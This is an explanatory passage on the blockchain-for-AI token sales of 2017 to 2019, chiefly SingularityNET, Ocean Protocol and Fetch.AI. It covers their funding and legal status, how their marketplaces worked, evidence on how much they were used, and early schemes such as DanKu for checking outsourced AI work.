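# Blockchain-for-AI ventures of 2017 to 2019 and what became of them

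## What was a token sale, and why did AI projects hold one?

Blockchain-for-AI ventures were companies and foundations that tried to build artificial intelligence services on the kind of technology behind Bitcoin, mostly between 2017 and 2019. Some planned open marketplaces where developers would sell AI services. Others planned registries of AI agents (programs that act for a user), or AI systems that users would direct by vote. Dozens of them paid for the work by selling digital tokens to the public, often before they had a product. SingularityNET, Fetch.AI and Ocean Protocol were among the best known, and in 2024 the three formed the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (ASI Alliance) to merge their tokens.

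### The parts of a token sale

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep, designed so that no single party can quietly change past entries. The computers group new transactions into batches called blocks, and each block contains a short mathematical fingerprint of the one before it. Anyone who altered an old payment would change that block's fingerprint, break the link to every later block, and have a copy that visibly differed from everyone else's. In its *Investor Bulletin* on token sales, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investments, compares a blockchain to a stock ledger, the list of who owns a company's shares.

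Bitcoin's blockchain mostly records payments. Ethereum, a later blockchain with its own currency, ether, also runs smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move funds by fixed rules. For example, a contract could send back 1,000 tokens for every ether it receives and stop at the millionth token, without anyone handling the sales. Every computer in the network repeats the calculation, so only small programs are practical. AI models need far too much computation, so in nearly all the designs the AI ran off-chain, on ordinary computers, while payments and records stayed on-chain, on the blockchain.

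A token is a tradable unit that a project can create and sell on a blockchain. Creating one takes only a short smart contract that records how many tokens each person holds. Projects sell utility tokens as a way to pay for or use a service, not as shares in a company. Josh Liggett, an analyst at the investment firm OurCrowd, likened them to arcade tokens that people can buy before the arcade opens. The tokens work only in that arcade, their supply is fixed, and their price moves with demand after opening day, so early buyers hope many people will come.

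In Liggett's account, companies also liked the word "utility" because it made a token sound less like a security, meaning an investment such as a share or a bond. US law requires anyone selling a security to register the sale with the SEC or qualify for an exemption, and a token for playing games does not sound like a security. The SEC did not think the label settled the matter. In July 2017 it published its findings on The DAO, a 2016 investment fund named after the term decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), an organization in which token holders are meant to control the funds and rules by voting. The SEC concluded that The DAO's tokens were securities, and that whether other tokens were securities would depend on the facts of each sale.

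In a token sale, or initial coin offering (ICO), a project sells tokens to fund its development. The project publishes a white paper, which explains its design and plans to buyers, and announces a date and usually a maximum amount to raise, called the hard cap. Buyers send ether or another currency, and a smart contract credits them with tokens. Holders can then resell their tokens on online exchanges at the market price.

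Token buyers got less than investors usually get when they fund a startup. The consulting firm PwC compared ICOs with venture capital in its *5th ICO / STO Report* (2019). Venture investors get ownership and voting rights, and they examine a company before they pay. ICO buyers had "no associated investor rights", though a project's community might press for some, and any vetting was left to that community, "if done at all".

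### SingularityNET's sale of December 2017

SingularityNET had three prominent founders: Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and chief scientist of the robot maker Hanson Robotics; David Hanson, that company's founder; and Simone Giacomelli, a blockchain specialist at the Italian firm Vulpem Ventures. They proposed a marketplace where AI programs would sell services to customers and to each other. Its currency would be the AGI token, named after artificial general intelligence, or AI with the broad abilities of a person. *Will Blockchain Help Democratize And Improve AI?* (The Innovator, October 2017) reported that the team expected a preliminary network in November and one that customers could use in mid-2018. People who bought tokens in December therefore paid months before the service was due.

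Sophia, a humanoid robot from Hanson Robotics with the title of Chief Humanoid, announced SingularityNET's token sale at the Web Summit conference in Lisbon, as Motley (2017) reported in *SingularityNET is launching an ICO to help fund their blockchain-based AI platform*. Goertzel also showed the robot at a blockchain event in San Francisco, and the project took part in others in Italy, Singapore and London, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Creating a Blockchain-Based Network of Interoperable Artificial Intelligences*. The white paper was then still a confidential draft, and Goertzel gave the magazine extracts from it. The marketing lead had already worked on two other projects' token sales, as Davids, Jedd and Tartakovsky noted in *SingularityNET (AGI) ICO Analysis*, their review for prospective buyers.

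In a short note on his own website, *SingularityNET’s Ben Goertzel has a grand vision for the future of AI*, Goertzel (2017) credited the money to some "great new collaborators" and to "6 months of hard work on PR, fundraising, tokenomic design and legalese". ("Tokenomic design" means deciding how many tokens to create, who gets them and what they can be used for.) His list does not include software, although he had chaired OpenCog, the open-source AI project on which SingularityNET meant to build, for nine years. The note is brief and partly personal, so it would be unfair to read too much into the omission, but it is the seller's own account of what brought in the funding.

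The design fixed the supply at one billion tokens. Davids, Jedd and Tartakovsky report that 50% were for sale, 20% were for a reward pool, 18% were for the founders, 8% were for the SingularityNET foundation and 4% were for people who helped the campaign. The hard cap was $36 million. If that sum paid for all 500 million tokens on offer, the average price was 7.2 cents, and at that price the founders' 180 million tokens were worth about $13 million on paper. A vesting schedule released the founders' share gradually.

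The sale opened on 21 December, although Motley had given the date as 8 December. The team described the sale in an email to supporters, which one of them reposted as *Singularity TGE Sells Out In 66 secs* (TGE, for "token generation event", is another name for a token sale). For the first 24 hours, each person could spend no more than 5 ether. The team lifted that limit on 22 December, and the remaining tokens sold in 66 seconds. SingularityNET's press release, which FinSMEs (2017) printed in full, gave the selling time as under 60 seconds, but that describes only this last stage.

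Ether traded at around $800 when the sale opened, so the limit was roughly $4,000 per person. More than 20,000 people registered, but identity and anti-money-laundering checks cut them to 5,000, and over 4,000 took part, according to the email. Even if all 5,000 had spent their full 5 ether, they would have supplied only about $20 million. The first day did spread tokens widely, as the team said it wanted, but the other $16 million or more must have come from purchases above the limit, either in the uncapped minute or through the private agreements that Motley mentions.

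The $361 million of demand in the press release deserves less weight than the $36 million. It is the total 20,000 registrants said they would like to spend, about $18,000 each, before the checks removed three quarters of them. They were registering interest, not paying, and people who expect rationing have reason to ask for more than they want. SingularityNET supplied both figures, but outsiders can use Ethereum's public record to trace the ether that changed hands, whereas the list of registrants was private and no independent count of it is public.

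Buyers in SingularityNET's sale received tokens they could use to buy and sell AI services once the marketplace opened. Motley said the tokens would also serve as a tool for democratic governance. SingularityNET offered buyers no equity and no claim on its profits. Fetch.AI likewise stated in its *General Disclaimer and Conditions* that its tokens did not represent shares or rights to capital, profit, returns or income.

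Many buyers wanted a return anyway, and the pitch encouraged them. The Innovator described the opportunity for early members as a rise in the tokens' price as the AI got smarter and the network became more valuable. That is close to the American legal idea of a security. Under the Supreme Court's 1946 Howey test, a deal is an investment contract, a type of security, if people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. The law firm Cooley had warned in October 2017 that buyers who pay before a token works tend to expect such profits, so sellers may be selling securities without meaning to. Davids, Jedd and Tartakovsky applied the Howey test to the AGI token and thought it unlikely to count as a security. Ten days before the sale opened, the SEC's chairman, Jay Clayton, repeated that many token sales were in effect securities offerings that sellers should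 register, as Davies (2017) reported in *Bitcoin’s Insane Rise Has Initial Coin Offerings Going Gangbusters*.

### The reasons founders gave

Goertzel began his public case with ownership, telling Wired, in remarks that Motley quotes, that "a few companies essentially owning AI" was not best for humanity. He argued that those companies were hiring the researchers and buying the startups, so human-level AI would eventually come from them. In a later opinion piece, Goertzel (2019) extended the argument to data: large corporations held people's emails, photos and medical information, and so controlled what AI learned from them. The Sociable reported in 2019 that the project's supporters did not yet regard decentralized control as crucial, but expected it to become critical as AI grew more powerful.

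Founders also wanted to pay contributors around the world who had no common employer. The Innovator noted that plenty of AI code was already on public sites such as GitHub, but customers outside the technology industry could not easily use it. SingularityNET would let developers sell to those customers directly. Smart contracts would let several AI programs share a job, agree on a price and pay one another. Members of the public would earn too, because the blockchain would trace whose data had produced a benefit. Sensay, a chatbot company, had a similar idea on a smaller scale. According to International Business Times, its founders wanted people to earn cryptocurrency for sharing knowledge in conversations from which the chatbot learned.

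None of this strictly requires a new currency, since app stores pay developers in many countries with ordinary money. A project's own token let the founders raise cash in advance, and their motives were the same as those of other token issuers in 2017. In slides for a talk a week before the SingularityNET sale, the law firm K&L Gates (2017) listed what attracted issuers to ICOs. The money came fast, and the founders' ownership was not diluted because they gave away no shares. There were also no liquidation preferences, the terms that let venture investors take their money out first when a company is sold or wound up.

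For SingularityNET, having no shareholders was part of the mission as well as a convenience. The founders promised to devote some of the network's AI to causes such as medical research and education in developing countries, which they believed companies with ordinary shareholders were less likely to do. Goertzel also wanted to raise a large sum. "We’ll be competing with Google and Facebook", he told Bitcoin Magazine, and "a war chest" would make that easier. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported about $16.6 billion of research and development spending for 2017, or some $45 million a day, which was more than SingularityNET's entire sale raised.

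The technical pitch made more sense in 2017 than it may seem to now. "You have one AI that plays Go, one AI that drives a car", Goertzel told Verdict AI, adding credit card fraud detection as another example. This was a fair description of a time when cloud companies sold image recognition, translation and speech as separate services. Large language models were not yet products. Google researchers had published the transformer, the network design behind those models, only that June, and ChatGPT was five years away. If every AI system does one narrow thing, somebody has to connect them, and it was reasonable to guess that broad ability would come from many specialized programs trading with each other. SingularityNET's team went further in the draft white paper and predicted that a "collective intelligence" could emerge from the trade. Instead, single companies achieved broad ability by training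 single very large models. That weakened the case for a broker between narrow programs, but hardly the worry about a few firms owning AI.

### Five kinds of promise

Other projects funded work on other parts of AI the same way. *An Overview of Blockchain Integration with Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (Lopes and Alexandre, 2019) surveyed such platforms and found that there was still no clear understanding of what the field could become.

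| Kind of promise | What the project offered | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI services | A market where developers sell the use of their AI programs | SingularityNET |
| Data | Payment for people and firms that share data or knowledge with AI developers | Ocean Protocol, Sensay |
| Computing power | Rental of other people's machines for AI and other heavy work | DeepBrain Chain, iExec |
| Agent identity | Records that help people and AI agents find and recognize an agent and decide whether to trust it | BotChain, Fetch.AI |
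| Governance | Votes for token holders on what an AI network does | SingularityNET |

The rows overlap. SingularityNET appears twice because holders could use its token both to pay and to vote, and Fetch.AI could have gone under AI services. Fetch.AI's *Token Overview*, written before its main network opened, describes plans to provide agents with search, discovery, predictions and "trust information". Developers needed the token even to take part in the public test network. The issuer kept 20% of the supply, which was to vest over four years.

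### The boom and the collapse

AI projects were a small part of the rush to hold token sales. PwC's *4th ICO / STO Report* (2019) gives the fullest yearly series, and PwC (2020) extends the count to October 2019. The 2019 row includes sales run through exchanges.

| Period | Completed sales | Amount raised |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 49 | $0.25 billion |
| 2017 | 552 | $7.0 billion |
| 2018 | 1,132 | $19.7 billion |
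| January to October 2019 | more than 380 | $4.1 billion |

SingularityNET raised $36 million, nearly three times the average 2017 sale of $12.8 million but only about half of one percent of that year's total. None of the fifteen largest sales on PwC's list was by an AI project. Two very large sales inflated the 2018 total. EOS, a blockchain for running applications, raised $4.1 billion, and the messaging company Telegram raised $1.7 billion. Without them, the 2018 total was just under $14 billion, still about twice that of 2017.

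The yearly total for 2018 also hides a sharp fall in the second half of the year, in both the number of sales and the money raised. The monthly figures can mislead too, because PwC counted each sale in the month it closed. The June 2018 peak of almost $5.9 billion includes $4.1 billion from EOS, which had been selling tokens for most of the previous year.

All such totals are rough, so although the market clearly fell, the exact size of the fall is uncertain. Autonomous Research, a financial research firm, had counted just over $4 billion for 2017 by the middle of December, according to Davies, well short of PwC's figure for the full year. The counts for 2019 are further apart. ForkLog's *Amount of Funds Raised in Q1 2019 via ICOs Dramatically Falls* (2019) reports that the tracking site TokenData found only $118 million in the first quarter, 58 times less than a year before, while PwC counted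 $3.3 billion for January to May. A single $1 billion sale in May by the exchange Bitfinex explains part of the difference, and PwC's wider definition of a token offering probably explains some more. The underlying records are also incomplete. The dataset behind *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026), which covers 2014 to 2021, lacks amounts for about 38% of projects, and the top 5% of sales account for about 65% of the money.

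PwC attributed the decline to falling cryptocurrency prices and to a shift toward security token offerings, which are token sales that follow securities law. By PwC's own count, security token offerings raised $442 million in 2018, far too little to replace what ICOs had lost. Falling prices mattered more, as the combined value of all cryptocurrencies dropped from roughly $800 billion in January 2018 to a low of about $110 billion in February 2019. Buyers usually paid in ether or bitcoin, so the same contribution was worth fewer dollars, and people who had grown rich on those currencies had less to spend. Liggett, at OurCrowd, reported that most experts blamed scams and regulators.

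Fetch.AI held its public sale that same February through the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. By then, selling through an exchange was becoming the usual format. The exchange vetted the project, sold the tokens to its own registered customers, and then listed the tokens for trading. It earned revenue from the projects it accepted.

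## How were the AI marketplaces meant to work, and did anyone use them?

SingularityNET, Ocean Protocol and Fetch.AI each set out to run a market that no single company would own. SingularityNET's was for AI services, Ocean's was for data, and Fetch.AI's was for deals between software agents. All three eventually released working software.

### Buying a prediction on SingularityNET

A developer who wants to sell an AI service first lists it in a registry, a smart contract that customers can search by organization, service name or tag, as SingularityNET explains in its code repository. The model stays on the developer's own server, where the developer also runs a program called a daemon. According to SingularityNET's *snet-daemon* (2018), the daemon receives customers' requests, checks the payment and then passes the requests to the model. The developer does not have to put any blockchain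 code into the model.

Each blockchain transaction takes time and costs a fee, so SingularityNET used payment channels to avoid needing one for every request. A buyer locks up a sum of tokens for one seller, then signs it over bit by bit, off-chain. The tokens sit in an escrow contract, a smart contract that holds money until the agreed conditions are met. *MultiPartyEscrow contract*, the project's guide to this contract, describes it as a simple wallet for deposits and withdrawals combined with a set of one-way channels from clients to service providers.

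In an invented example, a shop wants to label 100 product photos, and a developer charges 0.5 AGI per photo. The shop deposits 100 AGI in the escrow contract and locks 60 of them in a channel to this developer, which expires in 30 days. It can withdraw the other 40 at any time. With the first photo, the shop sends a signed note that entitles the developer to 0.5 AGI. With the second, it sends a note for 1 AGI, which replaces the first, and so on up to a note for 50 AGI with the hundredth photo. The developer submits only the last note to the blockchain, where the contract checks the shop's signature and pays out 50 AGI. After the channel expires, the shop can take back the 10 AGI left in it. The 100 purchases need only a handful of blockchain transactions.

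| Step | Where it happens | What protects the two sides |
|---|---|---|
| The developer lists the service | On-chain | The blockchain records who made the entry. Nothing checks that the description is true. |
| The shop locks 60 AGI | On-chain | The contract holds the tokens, so the shop cannot spend them elsewhere. |
| The shop sends a photo and a signed note | Off-chain | The signature limits what the developer can claim. |
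| The model labels the photo | Off-chain | Trust in the developer |
| The developer claims 50 AGI | On-chain | The contract checks the signature and the amount. |
| The shop takes back 10 AGI | On-chain | The contract enforces the expiry date. |

Much like a monthly bill, a payment channel combines many small charges into one payment, but neither side has to give the other credit. The developer knows the money is there, and the shop knows nobody can take more than it has signed for. If the first ten labels are useless, the shop can stop, having lost 5 AGI.

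*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey by university and industry researchers, describes SingularityNET's escrow as releasing payment only on delivery, which slightly overstates what it guarantees. The contract can check signatures and amounts, but it has no access to the photos or the labels, and the seller controls the daemon that checks the payment. A dishonest developer could accept a note and return nothing, though probably not many times before the shop noticed. Other projects attempted the harder problem of having a blockchain check the AI's work. The shop also has to trust the developer with its photos. That hardly matters for pictures of shoes, but a buyer sending medical scans would want a contract with a company it could sue.

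Setup also took some effort. Before the first request, a new customer needed a digital wallet and a supply of AGI, whose dollar price could change considerably during the month that the tokens were locked. Each channel served one seller, so trying ten image labelers meant opening ten channels and paying a blockchain fee for each. At the sale's average price of 7.2 cents per token, the shop's 50 AGI came to $3.60, and few people would go to that trouble for so small a purchase. The design made more sense for a firm that would call one service many thousands of times, but such firms usually want an invoice in ordinary money and customer support they can phone when the service stops working.

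### Buying data on Ocean

Ocean was meant to fix a mismatch between the companies that had data and the companies that could use it. In slides for a European Space Agency workshop, Ocean Protocol (2018) proposed to connect more than 1,000 enterprises with more than 1,000 AI startups. The design went through several versions. Ocean Protocol's roadmap lists the first beta in April 2019, but the datatoken, which the later market depends on, does not appear until October 2020.

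The technical white paper by Ocean Protocol (2022) compares the later design to recorded music. Each dataset has one data NFT (a non-fungible, or one-of-a-kind, token), which is like the master tape. The NFT's owner holds the copyright or exclusive rights to the dataset and can issue any number of datatokens, which are like CDs. Anyone who holds one datatoken may use the dataset.

To sell a dataset, the publisher leaves the file where it is, perhaps on Google Drive or in Amazon's cloud, and records its encrypted web address on the blockchain. The publisher then creates datatokens and sets a price in OCEAN, the project's main token. A buyer swaps OCEAN for one datatoken and sends it to a program called Provider, which decrypts the address and delivers the file.

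The white paper argues for using a blockchain because it stops buyers from sharing access. A buyer can give an ordinary password or access key to any number of friends and still use it, but a datatoken has only one holder at a time, so a buyer who gives it away loses access. Datatokens protect only the key, however, and a buyer who has downloaded the file can still copy it. Allen and colleagues point out that resale is harder to police for data than for songs, since a reseller can alter a dataset, split it up or mix it with others and still have something useful. They also describe a problem with quality that datatokens did not solve either. Buyers cannot judge a dataset they have not seen, and any sample the seller offers gives away part of the value.

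Ocean's better answer to copying was compute-to-data, released in May 2020. The data stays where it is, and the buyer's algorithm is sent to it. In the white paper's example, Alice, a data scientist, buys access to Bob's private data. Bob approves her algorithm, runs it next to his data, and keeps the resulting model. Alice sends in new cases and sees only the model's predictions. Looser versions let Alice take away the trained model, a simple average, or artificial data with similar statistics. This could suit a hospital that wants outside researchers to learn from its scans but cannot legally send them out.

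The white paper says Bob only has to decide whether to trust the algorithm not to leak personal information. He can read the code or try it in a sealed test environment. This may be manageable for a hospital with a good technical team, but it is hard for most data owners because a trained model can memorize parts of its training data. The white paper recognizes this risk and gives linear models and small neural networks as examples of models Bob might safely release, but by 2022 most of the excitement in AI was about very large neural networks. Alice also has to trust Bob, since she never sees the data her algorithm ran on.

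The marketplace was also less free of middlemen than it sounded. According to the white paper, Ocean Market had no single owner or controller, yet the same paper states that the Ocean Protocol Foundation ran the site. After a complaint about stolen or sensitive data, the foundation could put a dataset or seller "in purgatory", which restricted what people could do with them. Publishers could run the Provider program themselves or leave it to a third party such as Ocean Market, which would then hold the key to their data. The market clearly needed some process for complaints, and other people could build their own markets on the same contracts, but most newcomers would have used the foundation's site.

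### Agents that trade on Fetch.AI

Fetch.AI had the most ambitious plan. According to Unlock Blockchain, its early promises included a ledger that could handle millions of transactions per second at almost no cost. The computers that secured the ledger would do machine learning instead of throwaway calculations, and a "collective super intelligence" would grow as more people used the network. Agents would trade within the Open Economic Framework, which a company post, *Putting Fetch.ai's Open Economic Framework in Context*, describes as a combination of directories, wallets, records of past transactions and the software connections between them.

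The agent software that followed was more modest. *Autonomous Economic Agent Framework*, a 2022 paper by Minarsch, Favorito and colleagues at Fetch.AI, defines an agent as a program that acts for an owner with little or no interference and tries to create economic value for the owner. The agent runs on its owner's computer and uses the blockchain only for payments and binding commitments.

An agent selling weather readings, for example, registers its offer with a search service. A buyer's agent finds the seller through the service and asks for terms. The two exchange proposals in a fixed message format until one of them accepts or breaks off. If they agree, the buyer's agent pays in tokens and the seller's agent sends the readings. The search service did most of what a marketplace does, which is to bring buyers and sellers together, but it was still centralized at the time of the paper. The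 researchers expected that a decentralized one could easily replace it.

Inside each agent, modules called skills handle particular tasks and propose deals. Only one component, the decision maker, can use the wallet. It compares each proposal with the owner's goals and preferences and either signs or refuses. This sensibly prevents a faulty skill from spending the owner's money on its own. But the quality of the agent's decisions then depends on the decision maker, and Minarsch and colleagues concede that this component was "underdeveloped". It could handle simple cases in which the owner's preferences were easy to write as a formula.

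The blockchain helped most when both sides of a deal were tokens. *Trading Agent Competition with Autonomous Economic Agents*, a case study of the software, describes agents that traded with one another using their own strategies and settled on a blockchain. Minarsch and colleagues explain that each agent held a basket of digital assets and that trades were atomic, meaning both transfers in a swap went through or neither did. When the seller offers something that isn't a token, such as a weather reading, the blockchain can guarantee that the seller gets paid but not that the reading arrives or is correct.

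A later paper on Fetch.AI's technology, by researchers at the company and the University of Oxford, helps explain why such agents had trouble finding users. In *Fetch.ai*, Wooldridge, Bagoly and colleagues (2025) ask why an earlier wave of agent software, around the turn of the century, never caught on. They put much of the blame on the difficulty of telling an agent what you want. A human assistant knows that a traveler from London to Delhi will not accept a nine-hour stopover in Moscow to save £10. Nobody can spell out every such preference in advance, and until very recently no AI could work them out from ordinary language. They also cite weak hardware and tools that did not fit the way software developers worked.

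Large language models have since removed much of the language problem, but Fetch.AI held its public sale more than a year before OpenAI released GPT-3. On Wooldridge and colleagues' account, buyers were funding an economy of agents before agents could understand their owners well enough to be trusted with ordinary errands. An economics paper about the project also warned that successful platforms would have to "add value beyond simple matching of buyers and sellers". Fetch.AI quoted this conclusion in its post *On the Evolution of Digital Economies*, agreed with it, and expected machine learning to supply the extra value.

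### What the records of use show

None of the three projects appears to have published audited yearly figures for customers, sales and revenue. Their blockchains provide only some of this information. For example, anyone can add up the tokens that developers claimed from SingularityNET's escrow contract, because every claim is a public transaction. But one claim can cover a single request or ten thousand, and the record does not show whether the customer was independent or the developer using a second account. The remaining evidence is scattered, and most of it comes from the projects themselves.

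SingularityNET opened its beta marketplace on Ethereum on 28 February 2019, about eight months after the mid-2018 date the team had given before the sale. The Sociable described it as a kind of app store for AI, aimed at companies and developers, and quoted the team's announcement that "AI is now decentralized". Sandra Leow, an analyst at the crypto research firm Nansen, wrote in *Quick Insights*, an undated note evidently from early 2023, that the platform was still in beta five years after the sale and had "no functional product".

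The second half of that verdict is too harsh if taken literally, since developers had been able to list services and take payment through the beta since 2019. Leow was writing a short note for traders and repeated the claim that the token sale took just under a minute, so she had probably not investigated SingularityNET closely. Her remark is better read as a judgment that customers had not come to rely on the marketplace, and there is little evidence against that. She also thought that Fetch.AI had yet to deliver a "killer application" and that Ocean showed no visible growth or market fit, although by her figures Ocean had raised about $31 million in four rounds between January 2018 and May 2019.

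Leow's note also shows why a token's price is a poor guide to how much people use the product. SingularityNET's token had risen more since the start of 2022 than any other in her group of AI tokens. She connected the rally to OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT had nothing to do with SingularityNET's marketplace.

Few developers seem to have taken an interest in SingularityNET's daemon, the program that connects a developer's model to the marketplace. In March 2026, when the daemon had been public for more than seven years, the open-source tracking service Ecosyste.ms recorded 52 stars and 64 forks for it. (On the code-sharing site GitHub, a star is a bookmark and a fork is a copy that someone makes to work on.) Hugging Face's library for running language models has well over 100,000 stars. People can use software without starring or forking it, so these numbers do not measure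 how many sellers the marketplace had.

The largest concrete figures come from Fetch.AI's Agent Worlds, a public competition that ran in four stages from October 2020 to February 2021. Participants downloaded a ready-made agent, connected it to a public source of weather or transport data, and put down a small deposit in cryptocurrency. According to Minarsch and colleagues, more than 2,000 agents competed and completed over 110,000 transactions, or about 55 each. The researchers wanted to demonstrate that the software could run outside the laboratory, and these figures are good evidence that it could.

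The only buyer of the data was an agent that the researchers had built and were running themselves. Several times a day it picked a type of data and a city, and bought from every registered seller that offered it. The data came from public sources, the payments ran on a test network, and participants earned a tiny reward for each sale. Fetch.AI was in effect paying people to try its software, as companies often do with new products, so the number of transactions is not evidence that anyone wanted to buy the data.

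Ocean's most striking figure also measures supply rather than use. In July 2025, Ocean Protocol announced on the messaging service Telegram that people had launched over 1.71 million Ocean Nodes, programs that offer a computer's resources to the network. The same message promised "paid jobs" in the next phase, due to begin in September, so these nodes were launched before the program had paid work for them. Even as a measure of supply the figure is uncertain, because one person can launch many nodes. A better sign of outside interest is the white paper's mention of a data market for transport that the carmaker Daimler built on Ocean's code, though one named company is far fewer than the thousand enterprises on the 2018 slides.

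All these figures are about sellers, probably because it is much easier to reward people for selling than for being real customers. A marketplace has to attract both groups at once, since buyers stay away if there is little to buy and sellers leave if nobody buys. Allen and colleagues note that this applies to data markets as much as to shops or social networks. Tokens looked like a solution because a project could use them to reward people for joining early. Ocean's slides called this the "Super Power" of blockchain: you "get people to do stuff by rewarding them with tokens". Rewards can bring in sellers, or at least people who run the seller's software, but a person who is paid to buy may have no use for the product.

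Broader reviews also describe adoption as weak, although neither of the two main ones measured it. Kersic and Turkanovic (2024) analyzed 71 studies of such systems in *A Review on Building Blocks of Decentralized Artificial Intelligence* and wrote that no decentralized network for AI was widely adopted. They said they relied on published designs partly because there were not several successful networks to compare. Allen and colleagues concluded in August 2026 that decentralized governance and infrastructure had "yet to see real adoption in the mainstream AI community". They compared how a range of data and model markets set prices, and found it unclear what decentralization changed about these markets except how people paid. Both groups worked mainly from papers and project documents, which can reveal gaps in the designs but not how many customers any one marketplace had or why other potential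 customers stayed away.

### The services that had no token

Developers wanted somewhere to share models and data, and other services gave it to them. Blythman, Arshath and colleagues (2023) compare several in *Decentralized Technologies for AI Hubs*. GitHub, which opened in 2008, stores software. Kaggle, from 2010, offers datasets, shared code and data science competitions. Hugging Face, from 2016, hosts models, datasets and small demonstration apps. All three are centralized and run on ordinary cloud computers. Blythman and colleagues worked at Algovera, a startup that favored the token-based approach, but they still credit these services with a significant part in making AI widely available.

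Their main complaint is that contributors do not share in the proceeds. GitHub sells a programming assistant that learned from its users' code, and Hugging Face charges for running models that its users uploaded. Of the services they compare, only Kaggle pays contributors, and it does so in prizes. A token market would let people charge for their work and keep control of it. The criticism is fair, but very large numbers of people contributed to these sites without pay. By the end of 2025, Hugging Face hosted more than two million models. Researchers post their work because they want others to use and cite it, and companies do so to attract customers and staff. For models and public data, then, lack of payment was not what held sharing back, and a system built to provide payment addressed a less urgent problem than its founders thought.

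According to Blythman and colleagues, Hugging Face succeeded because it standardized the code for transformer models, which saved developers work by giving them one way to use all of them. To use SingularityNET's marketplace, customers first had to get a wallet and tokens. In exchange, it offered independence from a central company, which many potential customers did not feel they needed.

Customers willing to pay for AI could already buy it from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which offered a support desk and a single account and bill for everything. Amazon alone reported about $108 billion of cloud revenue for 2024. The founders' worry about concentration was reasonable. Blythman and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies hold about two thirds of the cloud market. Allen and colleagues add that the owner of a central marketplace can hide how it sets prices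 and steer customers toward its own products.

A central operator can also set prices using information that independent sellers lack. On SingularityNET, each developer sets a price per request without seeing what customers pay across the market. Allen and colleagues describe research by Filippas and co-authors on a vehicle rental site that began setting prices itself instead of letting owners set them. Owners earned significantly more and renters paid less, although owners earned less for each hour that a vehicle was rented. The site had data on demand across the whole market, which individual owners lacked. The result may not carry over to AI models, but it is a reason to doubt that removing the operator makes a market work better.

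The tokenless services left one gap in private data, such as patient records, which hospitals do not post on sites like Kaggle. Of the three projects, Ocean had the clearest case for offering something the popular sites did not, because compute-to-data was designed for owners who want to earn money from data they cannot hand over. But the blockchain was not essential to it, because a hospital can run an approved algorithm on its own computers and bill the researcher in the usual way.

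### What they offer in late 2026

SingularityNET still has a marketplace. Allen and colleagues describe it as an open market for AI services such as computer vision, language processing and robotics. They report essentially the 2018 design, in which a provider lists a service on the blockchain, receives payment through escrow and runs the model on its own server. They name AGIX, the successor to the AGI token, as the currency, although it was one of the tokens that the ASI Alliance set out to merge. The developers were still maintaining the software on 1 March 2026, when they last updated the daemon's code. Ocean Protocol's *What is Ocean?* now presents Ocean as a protocol for "data and compute", with the nodes alongside datatokens and compute-to-data.

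Fetch.AI has changed the most. In *The Dawn of the Age of Agents*, it calls itself the backbone of an "Agent Economy", an idea that language models have made easier to sell than it was in 2019. Wooldridge and colleagues describe the product as of October 2025. It is built on the Almanac, a registry of agents on the blockchain. Agents pay a fee in FET, Fetch.AI's token, to register, and must renew their entries regularly so that the list does not fill up with inactive agents. They can also pay one another in FET. Developers write agents with a free software library and can connect them to a language model from any supplier.

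On top of this, Fetch.AI has built two services that look much like those of other AI companies. Agentverse is a cloud platform where developers can write, host and monitor their agents. Its search engine uses a centralized copy of the registry because that is faster than searching the blockchain. Developers can bypass Agentverse and use the registry directly, but then they have to keep their agents online themselves. The second service, ASI:One, is a proprietary language model that takes a request in plain English and finds agents to carry it out. Customers use it through a website or a programming interface, with a free tier for light use and paid tiers for heavier use.

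## Could a blockchain check that an AI had done the work?

A shop that buys photo labels through SingularityNET can check a few of them and stop paying if they are wrong. Many AI jobs are harder to check. Suppose a lender pays a stranger to run a large credit-scoring model on 10,000 loan applications. The stranger could run a much smaller model, or invent plausible scores, and keep the money saved on computing. The lender could catch this by running the large model itself, but then it would have no reason to hire anyone.

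*AZR*, a paper on checking AI work for blockchains, also notes that whoever receives a language model's answer, whether a person, a program or a smart contract, cannot rerun a model with billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) just to check it. *Ownership preserving AI Market Places using Blockchain*, by Somy, Kannan and colleagues (2020), describes the same problem in training, where a cloud provider skips the training it was hired to do and returns a dummy model.

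Customers of an ordinary cloud company rely on its reputation and on a contract they can enforce in court. Blockchain projects wanted anonymous strangers to do business with each other, so they needed another way to check the work. DanKu and Cortex had the blockchain run the model, while DeepBrain Chain paid people to inspect the machines.

### DanKu's prize contest

Algorithmia, a Seattle company with an ordinary online marketplace for algorithms, announced DanKu in February 2018. The company planned neither an ICO nor a new currency, according to VentureBeat's *Algorithmia launches Ethereum based AI competition*. *Trustless Machine Learning Contracts*, by Algorithmia engineers Kurtulmus and Daniel (2018), describes a contest in which a buyer posts a prize for the best model and a smart contract on Ethereum chooses the winner.

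With a dataset of 100 labeled examples, a contest would run like this:

1. The buyer splits the data into 20 groups of five, adds a random number to each group, and computes a fingerprint of each one, like those that link the blocks of a blockchain. The buyer sends the 20 fingerprints, the prize money and the deadlines to the contract. The random numbers stop contestants from working out the data by fingerprinting likely guesses.
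2. The contract picks 16 groups for training, using the fingerprints of recent blocks as a source of chance. The buyer publishes those groups, and the contract checks that they match the fingerprints. The other four stay secret.
3. Contestants train models on their own computers and send the finished parameters to the contract.
4. After the deadline, the buyer reveals the four test groups, and the contract checks them in the same way.
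5. Each contestant can have the contract run their model on the test data. The contract keeps track of the best score and pays the winner, or returns the prize to the buyer if no model was good enough.

Contestants cannot tune their models to test data they have not seen, and the buyer cannot avoid paying by swapping in impossible test questions at the end. The buyer might still try to influence which groups the contract picks, especially if the buyer also mines blocks and can discard an unhelpful one. Kurtulmus and Daniel therefore give the buyer only five blocks, or about a minute, to trigger the draw. There are 4,845 ways to choose 16 groups out of 20, so five tries give roughly a 0.1% chance of getting one particular split. With 10 groups the chance is 11%, and with 30 it is below 0.001%. These odds somewhat understate the risk, because a dishonest buyer may be happy with any of several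 lopsided splits.

If the buyer never reveals the test data, the contract scores the models on the training data instead. Kurtulmus and Daniel present this as a last resort. It favors a model that has merely memorized the examples, but it means someone still gets paid.

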